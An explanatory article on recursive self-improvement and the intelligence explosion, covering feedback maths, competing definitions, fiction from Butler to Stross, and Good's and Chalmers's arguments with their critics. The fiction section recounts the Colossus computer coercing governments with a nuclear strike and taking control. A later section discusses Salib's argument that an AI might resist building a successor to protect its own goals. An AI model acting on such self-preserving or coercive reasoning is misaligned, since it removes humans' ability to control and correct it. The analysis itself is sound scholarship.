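# Runaway feedback and self-accelerating growth in intelligent computing systems

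## What feedback is, and when it runs away

Runaway feedback in computing is the idea that a machine could use its own output to improve itself, and that each improvement could lead to the next until the machine's abilities grow without outside help. The idea appeared early in fiction, and the British mathematician I. J. Good gave it its best-known form in 1965, when he argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". It is now a practical question because the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use AI to do part of the work.

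People often conflate several claims about runaway feedback: that a system takes its own output as input, that it grows by itself, that it grows ever faster, and that it grows to infinity. A system can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the next, as ordinary sound equipment shows.

### A microphone and a loudspeaker

A singer's voice enters a microphone, an amplifier strengthens it, and a loudspeaker sends it into the room. Some of that sound reaches the microphone and is amplified again. This is an example of feedback, which occurs when a system's output returns as an input. The feedback is positive when the returning signal adds to the original and negative when it works against it. A household thermostat uses negative feedback because it switches the heating off when the room gets warm.

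How loud the room gets depends on the gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies the signal. Let the singer hold a steady note of strength 1. With a gain of 0.5, the first trip adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, then 0.125, and the total creeps up to 2. There is a quicker way to find that total. At a settled level S, the sound consists of the singer's 1 plus the returning share gS, so S = 1 + gS, which gives S = 1/(1 − g). A gain of 0.9 therefore settles at 10 times the input. For a gain of 1.1 the formula gives −10, which is nonsense as a sound level, and the reason is that no settled level exists. (The formula covers negative feedback too. Flip the returning signal so that its peaks fall on the voice's troughs, and a gain of −0.5 settles at two thirds, quieter than the voice alone.)

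| Gain | After 1 trip | After 2 trips | After 5 trips | After 10 trips | After 50 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9.95 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 18.5 | 1,281 |

Sound travels three metres in about nine milliseconds, so fifty trips take less than half a second, and a howl seems to come from nowhere. It is hard to tell from the early columns alone which loop will howl. After two trips, the loop that will settle is at 2.7 and the loop that will howl is at 3.3.

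With a gain of 1.1, the howl grows only until the amplifier nears its maximum output. There the amplifier saturates, meaning that a stronger input no longer yields a proportionally stronger output, and the effective gain drops back to 1. The howl then holds at one volume. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage, often describes the start of a process well but turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve. Calling a process a runaway therefore describes only a stretch of its growth, and it takes separate evidence to establish where that growth will level off.

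### Three questions to ask of any system

1. **Feedback.** Does the system's output return as an input?
2. **Runaway.** With outside inputs fixed, does the percentage growth rate hold up until some limit intervenes?
3. **Self-sustaining acceleration.** With outside inputs fixed, does the percentage growth rate itself rise as the system improves?

Feedback alone does not make a technology's growth run away. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have feedback effects, and that AI has had them for a long time. Engineers have long used computers to design computer chips, yet the semiconductor industry, like agriculture, has needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady pace. Its percentage growth would have slowed if that effort had stayed constant.

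Compound interest is the case that trips people up. Put £100 in an account at 5 per cent and leave it alone. The interest joins the balance and earns interest in its turn, so there is feedback. The balance grows by 5 per cent every year with no new deposits, so it runs away, in the sense defined above. Does it accelerate? In pounds it certainly seems to, because the account earns £5 in its first year and nearly £10 in its fifteenth, and a chart of the balance bends upwards. But the percentage rate never moves, and each doubling takes the same 14 years. An accelerating account would need a bank that raised the rate as the balance grew: 5 per cent up to £200, say, then 10 per cent up to £400 and 20 per cent up to £800. The doublings would then take about 14, 7 and 4 years. (Whether such growth heads for infinity at some date is a further matter, and depends on the exact equation.)

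The runaway question also gives "momentum" a usable meaning. Growth has momentum if it continues at an undiminished percentage rate after the outside push stops increasing. In talk about technology, the word often means only that something has been growing for a while. The savings account and the howling loudspeaker both have momentum in the stricter sense. The singer can walk off the stage and the howl will keep building until the amplifier saturates. The loop with a gain of 0.9 lacks momentum, but the sound still rises for about twenty trips around the loop after the singer settles on a steady note, so an observer who stopped listening after five trips would wrongly conclude that it has momentum.

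### The loop in artificial intelligence

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, describes the usual process. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts passages from a huge body of human-made text and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Several rounds of fine-tuning follow, some of which use trial and error on scored tasks. Over the past year, these later rounds have started to use as much computing as pretraining, or more. When training ends, the developers freeze the weights.

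A frozen model is, in effect, a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies at once, and each copy, unlike a newly hired human expert, starts with everything the model has learnt. Genewein and colleagues add that a copy can include the memory state of a running system, which preserves its accumulated experience as well as its design.

Copies of a model do not ordinarily change its weights as they work, so when one copy finds a clever trick, the model stays the same. For the trick to count as feedback, a person or a program has to carry it back as code for training the next model, as data to train that model on, or as a tool or note that other copies use. A full loop therefore usually runs from a model to its successor, and seldom from a program to an edited version of itself.

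All of this takes compute, the field's word for computing power. Developers use it to train models, run them and test research ideas. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review, says the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 operations, which would take a machine doing a trillion operations a second about three million years. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. It affects the feedback loop directly, because if a new method halves the compute that each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Where the copies do research, that amounts to doubling the staff, and Ord describes models of AI progress that multiply compute by efficiency in this way.

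AI output already returns as an input to AI development. Genewein and colleagues list AI-assisted chip design and automated searches for better network designs among the weak feedback loops now at work. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, while people still chose most of the goals.

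Whether AI progress would run away is much harder to answer, because nobody has seen the outside inputs stop increasing. By the estimates that Genewein and colleagues collect, the compute spent on the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, as chips got cheaper and investment in them grew about 2.5-fold a year. Any graph of AI ability over that decade therefore combines whatever the loop contributes with what the extra money bought. Revenue from AI also pays for chips, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this in their fuller models as a feedback loop of its own, in which case compute is partly an inside input. A claim that AI progress has momentum is therefore incomplete without a list of the inputs that stay fixed.

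For acceleration, Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a ratio much like the gain of a microphone loop. It is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. The strength of the feedback is how much a more capable system raises the productivity of later research, after losses along the way. The effects of a small improvement compound over successive generations of systems if the ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

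The two thresholds look alike but mark different boundaries. A microphone loop with a constant gain above 1 runs away, and the sound grows by the same percentage on each trip. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth is a straight line, so amplification on that scale means the percentage rate rises. A value above 1 in Burtsev's model therefore means self-sustaining acceleration, which is a stronger condition than runaway.

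Burtsev also concludes from the model that speed alone is poor evidence of runaway feedback. A well-funded laboratory can progress quickly while its number stays below 1, and a system that has only just passed 1 may speed up too gradually to notice. Similarly, the first two columns of sound levels above are not enough to tell the loops apart. If the growing difficulty of research overtakes the feedback, the number falls below 1 again and amplification stops, unless a new research approach creates more room for improvement.

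### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The AI loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term that causes much confusion. Cunningham and colleagues trace its popularity to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was extending Good's argument, and find that people use it in three ways. Some mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology ever made. Others mean a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Still others mean feedback or acceleration, with or without full automation.

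As a result, companies appear to contradict one another when they may agree on the facts. Favaro and Clark use RSI to mean full automation, in which an AI system autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and write that "we are not there yet". *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI sees "early signs" of RSI in present systems. Even Anthropic can appear to hold both positions, because Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI merely helping to speed up AI research, and by that definition Anthropic was already seeing signs of it.

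The word "self" is also ambiguous. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" form, in which an AI rebuilds its own workings and keeps its memories and goals. Only the hard form matches the popular picture of a program rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement does not require a program to rewrite itself, since the process can take place across a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated tests and machines.

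In the sections that follow, RSI means AI systems contributing to the design of better AI systems, which contribute more in turn. This is close to Ord's deliberately broad usage, which ranges from people doing almost all the work to people doing none, and includes gains that soon fizzle out. Because the term is so broad, how much of the work people still do has to be stated each time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas Ord uses it for rapidly escalating capabilities in general. Ord's wider sense applies below unless otherwise noted.

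The strength of a feedback loop can vary separately from how much of the work people do, so full automation need not be the point at which growth takes off. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory where people check the AI's proposals can have a strong loop, provided that the checking is quick and the good proposals reach the next system. The loop can be weak even in a fully automated laboratory if most of the machines' proposals fail when tested.

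## Self-accelerating machines in fiction

Fiction writers imagined machines that improve machines long before engineers built any. To tell such a story, a writer has to decide details that can stay vague in an abstract argument: what is fed back as input, how long each cycle takes (the generation time), and what stops the growth, if anything does. The stories aren't evidence about real computers, though, because a writer can make a feedback loop as strong as the plot requires.

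### From breeding machines to building minds

The oldest example is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. The writer was Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on nineteenth-century ideas of machine evolution, he had obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching the colony. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and developing far faster than plants or animals. In his account, people carry out natural selection by keeping and refining the machines that serve them best.

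The loop therefore depends on people, because useful machines lead more people to spend their lives developing machines, and the better machines that result draw in more people still. Butler notes that machinery already helps to make machinery. The letter is inconsistent about whether machines will ever reproduce unaided. Butler first writes that people will always do this work, and a few lines later that machines may develop reproductive organs after all, because their owners would like them to. Either way, Butler expects machines to overtake humanity slowly, "in the course of ages". The only remedy in the letter is to destroy every machine at once, and Butler adds that if people find this impossible, they are already enslaved.

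In *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), published in *Amazing Stories*, an alien fleet attacks Earth in 2538 with a beam that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. Earth's thinking machines respond by building a better mind, F-1, which combines everything the existing science-machines know. They finish it in a day. F-1 then builds F-2, apparently within minutes, and burns out its own generators doing so. F-2 sees no point in repairing F-1, since "my type is better". F-2 then makes a being of pure force, which sends the invaders home, but by then only two humans are left alive.

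People spend six centuries developing machines, the machines build F-1 in a day, and F-1 builds F-2 in minutes. The next successor takes about a day, rather than appearing almost at once as those three figures would suggest. F-2 first has to build a power plant nearly 500 feet high, and when the first being the plant produces attacks F-2, F-2 destroys it and starts again.

Campbell also makes the decisive step depend on a human. F-1 cannot find the new source of energy by logic. Roal, a researcher, thinks of it while lying on a couch and musing about hydrogen atoms, and F-1 can then confirm it by working backwards from the answer. Growth ends with the beings of force, who still rule 125,000 years later and whom F-2 describes as eternal and omniscient. Campbell does not explain why such a being could not design something even better.

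### A slow loop in *The Last Question*

In Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956), machines design their own successors, yet progress is slow. Over ten trillion years, people ask a computer or its descendants six times whether anyone can reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe. Each time, the machine replies that it lacks the data for a meaningful answer.

In Asimov's story, the first computer, Multivac, adjusts and corrects itself because no human could do it quickly enough, although its attendants still feed it data and translate its answers. Much later, when humanity has spread through all the galaxies, people have no part in the design. Each Universal AC (the letters once stood for "automatic computer") designs and builds its own successor and passes on all its data. This is fully automated recursive self-improvement, but each cycle takes a million years or more because the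 machine must accumulate the data it needs to design something better. A faster processor would therefore not help it much.

The waits between machines also seem to lengthen. Planetary computers grew in size for a thousand years before a new component allowed them to shrink. A Universal AC needs a million years to prepare its successor, and the later Cosmic AC has been collecting data on the entropy question for a hundred billion years without getting enough. Asimov never says how much better each machine is than the last, so nobody can compute a growth rate. But if every successor were better by the same percentage while the waits grew longer, the percentage growth per year would fall, and the loop would not count as a runaway.

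A slow loop can still produce enormous growth. If each turn took a million years, ten trillion years would allow ten million turns, and a 1 per cent improvement on each turn would multiply the machine's ability by a number with about 43,000 digits.

The people in the story multiply much faster than their computers improve. The Galactic AC has abolished death, and the population now doubles every ten years. One character calculates that, after filling our own galaxy, humanity will fill a thousand galaxies in a hundred years, a million in a thousand years and the known universe in ten thousand. The first figure is right, because ten doublings make 1,024. The second is hopelessly low: a thousand years holds a hundred doublings, which is about 10^30 galaxies, and the two speakers have just put the number available at a hundred billion. They would run out in about 370 years. Energy is tighter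 still. Humanity uses two of the thousand "sunpower units" that the galaxy gives off each year, so nine more doublings, or ninety years, would use up the rest. (The character does say that energy demand is growing even faster than the population.)

The stars eventually die, ending all of this except the computer, which Asimov has moved into "hyperspace", where it needs neither matter nor energy. It stops receiving new data because nothing remains to observe. The machine then works through every possible relationship among the data it already holds, finds out how to reverse entropy, and restarts the universe. Asimov thus separates gathering information from drawing conclusions from it, and has the machine continue drawing conclusions after it can no longer gather information.

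### Hours for software, years for hardware in *Colossus*

The British novelist D. F. Jones published *Colossus* in 1966, and EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy* lists sequels from 1974 and 1977. In the novel, an American and a Soviet defence computer are linked and advance by exchanging knowledge. The film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, keeps that premise and gives unusually specific figures for the computers' advance. In *Colossus and the Singularity*, a post to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts, Fehlinger (2001) quotes much of the dialogue and interprets the plot as a runaway positive feedback loop.

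In the film, the United States hands its nuclear defences to Colossus, whose designer, Charles Forbin, assures reporters that it cannot think creatively. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, that American intelligence had missed. A diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds finishes in 6.45 seconds, and Forbin tells the President that the machine's computing power has risen about 200-fold, though the diagnostic implies about 170-fold. Colossus cannot yet change its hardware, so Fehlinger infers that it must be rewriting its own software, though the film never shows this.

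Colossus then obtains a line to Guardian. The machines' messages start with the multiplication table, reach calculus in less than an hour, and go on to mathematics that nobody in the room can follow. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus the Forbin Project* recounts that when the two governments cut the line, the machines punish them with a nuclear exchange, and the governments hastily restore the connection.

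Some of the traffic on the link between Colossus and Guardian is instruction, and Forbin guesses that Colossus is the teacher. This exchange can very quickly bring the weaker machine up to the level of the stronger one and pool what each has observed, but it cannot itself produce a theorem that neither machine had. Once both know the same things, further progress has to come from their own reasoning or from new data, and the link only ensures that a discovery by one reaches the other.

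Colossus cannot get better hardware over a telephone line. Near the end of the film, it issues drawings for a new computer complex on Crete. Builders will have to blast into the island, and half a million inhabitants will have to leave. Construction is expected to take five and a half years, about 48,000 times as long as the lesson from multiplication to calculus. The film therefore shows a software loop that takes hours inside a hardware loop that takes years, and Colossus admits that for now it needs some human skills. Nothing in the film stops the machine, and according to EBSCO, it is still humanity's guardian at the end of the third novel.

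Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that the characters talk about the machine's intelligence, but the film hardly demonstrates it. One of their early examples is a switch to a backup system after a satellite loses power, which is very basic automation.

### Growth that ends in collapse: *MS Fnd in a Lbry*

What if the quantity that feeds on itself is not ability but paperwork? Hal Draper's *MS Fnd in a Lbry* (1961) is a satire in the form of a report by an alien expedition, which has been trying to find out why a civilisation spanning many galaxies suddenly fell apart. (The title is "Manuscript Found in a Library" after a spelling reform has removed most of the vowels.)

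The civilisation begins with too many books. It shrinks them to microscopic size, moves them all into one building twenty-five miles square, and then learns to record text on molecules, electrons and finally quanta, until everything anyone has ever written fits into one drawer. Meanwhile, a scholar proves that knowledge is finite and that the civilisation is nearing the limit. New discoveries dwindle, and the storage problem seems permanently solved.

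But nobody can read the drawer without an index of code numbers, which has to stay large enough to read without an index of its own. People then make indexes to indexes, files of those, and catalogues of the files. Scholars compile bibliographies of bibliographies to the 437th level, and somebody writes a history of nearly every level. When all this has filled the asteroids, the librarians give in and compress it into a second drawer, which also needs an index. Researchers give up discovery to study how to get from the indexes to the knowledge, and their work produces more records to index. A speaker proudly tells graduating students that "hardly anybody knew anything any longer", but that everybody knew how to find out everything.

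Draper's indexes can only grow to fill planets if each layer takes up more room than the one beneath it, which corresponds to a gain above 1 in the microphone loop. If a catalogue took up a tenth as much room as the books, a catalogue of the catalogue a tenth of that, and so on for ever, the total would settle at 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11 times the space of the books alone. An ordinary catalogue is smaller than what it lists, so Draper has every level attract bibliographies, histories and a new branch of scholarship, each with its own indexes.

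The end begins with a routine repair, when a mechanic follows a reference to two others that lead back to the first. Only the original drawer of knowledge can resolve the circular reference, but when the chief librarian asks the system where the drawer is, the answer points to the same faulty entry. The drawer is lost somewhere in a near-galaxy of indexes, and a search party cannot communicate without the knowledge inside it. As staff leave their posts to help, more lines break down and draw in more staff, so positive feedback drives the decline as well.

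Draper's civilisation repeatedly runs out of storage space, and each time it finds more room or a denser way to record things. It collapses because nobody can find the knowledge any more. Its records grow exponentially while its knowledge levels off, so anyone who measured progress by counting records would have seen rapid progress until the collapse.

### Barriers, deliberate danger and an accelerating economy

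The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a different kind of limit on machine intelligence in *Golem XIV*, published in full in 1981. Golem is an American military computer that has lost interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. It explains that minds exist at separate levels and can improve gradually only within their own. To reach the next level, a mind has to take itself apart and rebuild, without knowing whether the result will work or still be the same mind. Golem eventually falls silent, and the people studying it cannot tell whether it has reached a higher level or destroyed itself. In Lem's book, feedback can be strong within each level and still fail to carry a mind from one to the next, a possibility that a smooth growth curve leaves out.

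In Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (1966), people start the process on purpose. A starship's control system depends on disembodied human brains, which break down far from Earth, and the crew must build a conscious machine to replace them or die. The mission's planners arranged the breakdown because they wanted an artificial consciousness but thought it too dangerous to attempt on Earth. They had already sent out several ships that failed. Until the machine wakes, the feedback comes mostly from the crew's trial and error, so the work is a human research project under extreme pressure. The machine then gains godlike power in a single step, and Herbert describes no intermediate generations.

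In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), the whole economy takes off, rather than a single machine, over three generations of one family. Software runs companies, the companies pay for more computing power, and that power runs more software, until trade moves too quickly for unmodified humans to take part and machines begin dismantling the planets for material. Early on, the narrator tracks an input to this growth, which is rare in fiction, by comparing the processing power of the babies born each day with that of the chips leaving the factories. Stross also includes a physical limit on expansion. Communication is slower and has less bandwidth farther from the star, so the great minds stay close to it, and the growth that consumed a solar system does not simply spread across the galaxy.

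### Missing failures and rising costs

Most of these writers leave out the time that experiments take. One of Campbell's science-machines builds a working shield from its own parts and elements in the soil before the humans finish discussing the problem. F-1 goes from Roal's hint to a working energy source without a failed attempt. In *Colossus*, Forbin announces that the two computers have confirmed a theory of the expanding universe. Confirming it would require measurements of distant galaxies, but the characters do not ask how two defence computers got them.

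Diminishing returns get even less attention. Discoveries never become harder for Campbell's and Jones's machines, although they ordinarily do in the industries described earlier, and this can stall a loop even when nothing breaks. Draper is the clear exception, describing a "thinner and thinner stream of discoverable knowledge". The lengthening waits in Asimov's story also suggest diminishing returns, though no character remarks on them.

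Fictional machines often improve themselves overnight, largely because a character has to live long enough to see what the machine becomes. Asimov made the process slower and needed new characters in almost every scene. Herbert included failed attempts by setting them before the book opens, and each ended in the loss of a ship.

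## The argument that machines designing machines lead to an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good tried to show, from premises that seem hard to deny, that real machines would build better minds, as Campbell's fictional F-1 could. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, predicted an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how this could happen. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and then need only a small percentage more to reach that of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

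The version that people quote today fills two sentences. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. A machine can far surpass humans at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
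3. Such a machine can therefore design a better machine than people can, and so one better than itself, since people designed it.
4. The better machine is in the same position as its designer, and the step repeats.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The fourth step is only implicit in the famous passage, but Good wrote elsewhere in the paper that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

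In a note to the 1962 essay, Good explains that "explosive" means far faster than any science has developed before, which is a much weaker claim than infinite growth. Good was also wrong about when the first premise would come true, guessing 1978 in the essay and then, in the paper, judging it more likely than not to happen before the end of the twentieth century. These errors count against Good's judgement of timing but not against the other steps of the argument, which only describe what happens once such a machine exists.

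The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 article, and his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) brought it into wider use. Vinge argued in the essay that the essence of a singularity is minds greater than human ones, and that without them technical progress would produce only a glut of riches that nobody could properly absorb.

### What "better" leaves open

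In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument to show opponents exactly what they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each claim holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning disasters, deliberate prevention or a lack of will to continue.

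Getting from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Copying a brain in software has a similar drawback, because improving the accuracy of an already faithful copy doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

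Yudkowsky's "seed AI" is a less demanding starting point, a program good enough at improving itself to begin the process even if it is poor at most other things. Chalmers accepts that the process could in principle start below human level. But he adds that humans are the clearest example of a system able to start it, and that it isn't obvious anything less intelligent could.

The last stage, from AI+ to AI++, corresponds to Good's third and fourth steps. Suppose the first AI+ is the best machine its human makers could design. It is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than itself. Its successor is a better designer again and can do the same. This reasoning holds at every step if more intelligence always brings more design ability. But the improvement can be of any size, and the argument would still hold if a successor were better by only one part in a billion.

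To close this gap, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He notes that the thesis might fail because a 10 per cent gain in intelligence could yield a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares that series with two others. All three start from a designer of ability 1.

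| Gain in each generation | After 1 | After 2 | After 10 | After 100 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.59 | 13,781 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.67 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% (halving) | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.21 | Below 1.22 |

Good's four steps all hold for the bottom row, where every machine is better than the one that designed it and the series never ends. Yet no machine in that row is ever 22 per cent better than the original designer. The gains in the middle row also shrink, but total improvement has no ceiling, so sceptics can't infer a limit from shrinking gains alone. Growth in that row is still too slow for an explosion. If superintelligence means 100 times the starting ability, a multiple that Chalmers uses as an example, the top row reaches it in 49 generations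 and the middle row needs about 60 billion billion.

Each generation of machines could also be better than the last but take longer to build, as the lengthening waits in Asimov's story suggested. Suppose the gain is still 10 per cent per generation, but the first successor takes a year to build and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Ability still grows without limit, but after seven generations and 127 years it has not quite doubled. Chalmers therefore treats an explosion of intelligence and an explosion of speed as logically independent, although they would reinforce each other if they happened together.

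*Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a blog post, notes that engineers learnt long ago to make tools that make other tools, with more precise results than anyone could achieve by hand. This "technological singularity" of lathes and milling machines alarmed nobody. However, people still had to design each new lathe, whereas under Good's second premise the machine does the design work as well.

Chalmers's argument requires the proportionality thesis to hold only for some kind of system that people can build and that can build more of its kind, and only over the limited number of steps that lead to superintelligence. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis, which he regarded as the most promising place to attack.

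### Brains, bodies and libraries

Good's first premise treats intelligence as something a system can have more of, whatever its surroundings. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected this in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a mind is intelligent only in relation to a particular body, environment and set of problems, and that most of what a person can do comes from outside the brain, from language, books, tools and other people. A child who grows up without human contact does not become a capable adult, however good the child's brain is. If so, improving the brain alone soon stops helping, because the surroundings set the limit. Chollet added that none of the billions of human brains so far, working alone, has designed an intelligence greater than its own, though civilisations might do so over a long time.

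Good's wording is weak here because his definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", but no single person designs an advanced computer. A machine could outdo every individual engineer at a chip company and still be worse at designing chips than the company. The third step follows only if the machine can design better than its makers working together, with all their instruments and accumulated knowledge.

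The best reply to Chollet's objection is that machines can have a culture too. Good wrote in 1962 that linked machines would be able to act as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate through slow speech. Every copy of a current model starts with much of what civilisation has written down, and thousands of copies can divide up the work. But they start without the results of experiments that nobody has run and the practical know-how that nobody has written down. The objection is therefore strongest as a claim about pace, because surroundings that improve more slowly than the machines could still hold them back.

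Some critics deny that there is any single property called intelligence that a person and a machine could have in different amounts. Chalmers replies that the argument does not need one. It needs only some ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability. If another ability, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, rises along with programming, it will explode too. This version is easier to defend because programming ability is easier to compare than intelligence, but its conclusion is narrower. An explosion in programming would increase only the abilities that depend on it, and Chalmers thinks the case is more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

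### Which "self" improves, and whether it wants to

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks people who expect an intelligence explosion soon what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. Today's AI agents are many instances of the same trained model, and Salvaggio argues that, left to themselves, they converge on the same tasks and repeat themselves, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. A loop that amplifies ability would need varied input and an automatic signal to replace human judgement wherever a person used to decide what counted as an improvement. Programming and mathematics offer such signals because a computer can check many answers, and training against those checks accounts for much of the recent progress in both fields. Salvaggio accepts that this progress is real but denies that it carries over to everything else a researcher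 does.

The main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Its designers gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents had to plan a study of each question, carry it out and interpret the results, and the scientists then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the rest. In particular, they persisted with approaches that had obviously failed instead of starting again.

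The experiment is good evidence that those agents did not meet Good's first premise, which covers all intellectual work, including deciding when to give up on an idea. It is much weaker evidence about what would follow if a later system did meet the premise, and Salvaggio expects believers in an intelligence explosion to make this point. But the experiment is a reason not to infer from programming skill alone that machines are about to begin a self-sustaining cycle of improvement.

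The argument does not require any individual to survive from one step to the next, as F-2 showed by leaving F-1 in ruins. Good remarked in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there were one or several. But a claim of self-improvement does need a boundary around what counts as the self. If the boundary encloses only a model's weights, hardly any AI improves itself, because people and programs outside the model do the training. If it encloses a whole company, the company is clearly improving itself, but people may be doing most of the improving. Moving the boundary halfway through an argument makes a company's ordinary progress sound like a program improving itself, which would be more surprising.

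Good's fourth step also assumes that each machine will build its successor when it can. Salib (2026) challenges this assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that a machine with its own aims has reason to fear a more capable successor that may not share them, just as its human makers had reason to fear the machine. Salib holds that this argument should lower estimates of existential risk from AI, though other dangers would remain.

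Good had come across the objection in a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. He replied in both his 1962 essay and his 1965 paper that such a machine could improve itself gradually instead, for instance by acquiring new equipment. This reply works for a machine that fears being replaced, but less well for one that fears its goals will change, since gradual alterations can change goals too. The fear about goals would not hold back a machine that had learnt to pass on its goals reliably, or one that had no lasting aims. Chalmers counts unwillingness among the defeaters, so for him it could stop an explosion without refuting the argument.

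### From whether to how much

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound idea and that machines may approach the human level, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Thorstad considers it an extraordinary claim that intelligence will grow rapidly through several orders of magnitude, and one that needs strong evidence. Thorstad also gives ordinary reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and physical resources run short. Thorstad allows that falling research productivity may not much hinder work that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A short burst of fast progress could therefore survive these objections, even if sustained growth to AI++ could not.

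Thorstad then finds little positive evidence for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's paper. Chalmers suggests that a 10 per cent gain in ability is likely to lead to a next step of well over 10 per cent, and gives the example of Alan Turing, who could design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers. Both criticisms seem right. They remove the support for the thesis, though they do not show that it is false.

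The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, expressed the same dispute as a fraction, which Thorstad examines in detail:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, adjusted for quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The formula is mainly useful for showing that a prediction requires assumptions about how these two quantities change as the machine improves.

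Suppose the machine does all the design work, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the optimisation power, and it starts out improving by 10 per cent a year. If recalcitrance stays the same, the machine still improves by 10 per cent a year after its intelligence has doubled, which is a runaway at a steady rate. If recalcitrance has halved by then, the rate has risen to 20 per cent, and the acceleration is self-sustaining. If recalcitrance has doubled, the rate has fallen to 5 per cent, and the growth is not a runaway. The machine keeps getting better at designing machines in all three cases, so Good's four steps are consistent with each of them.

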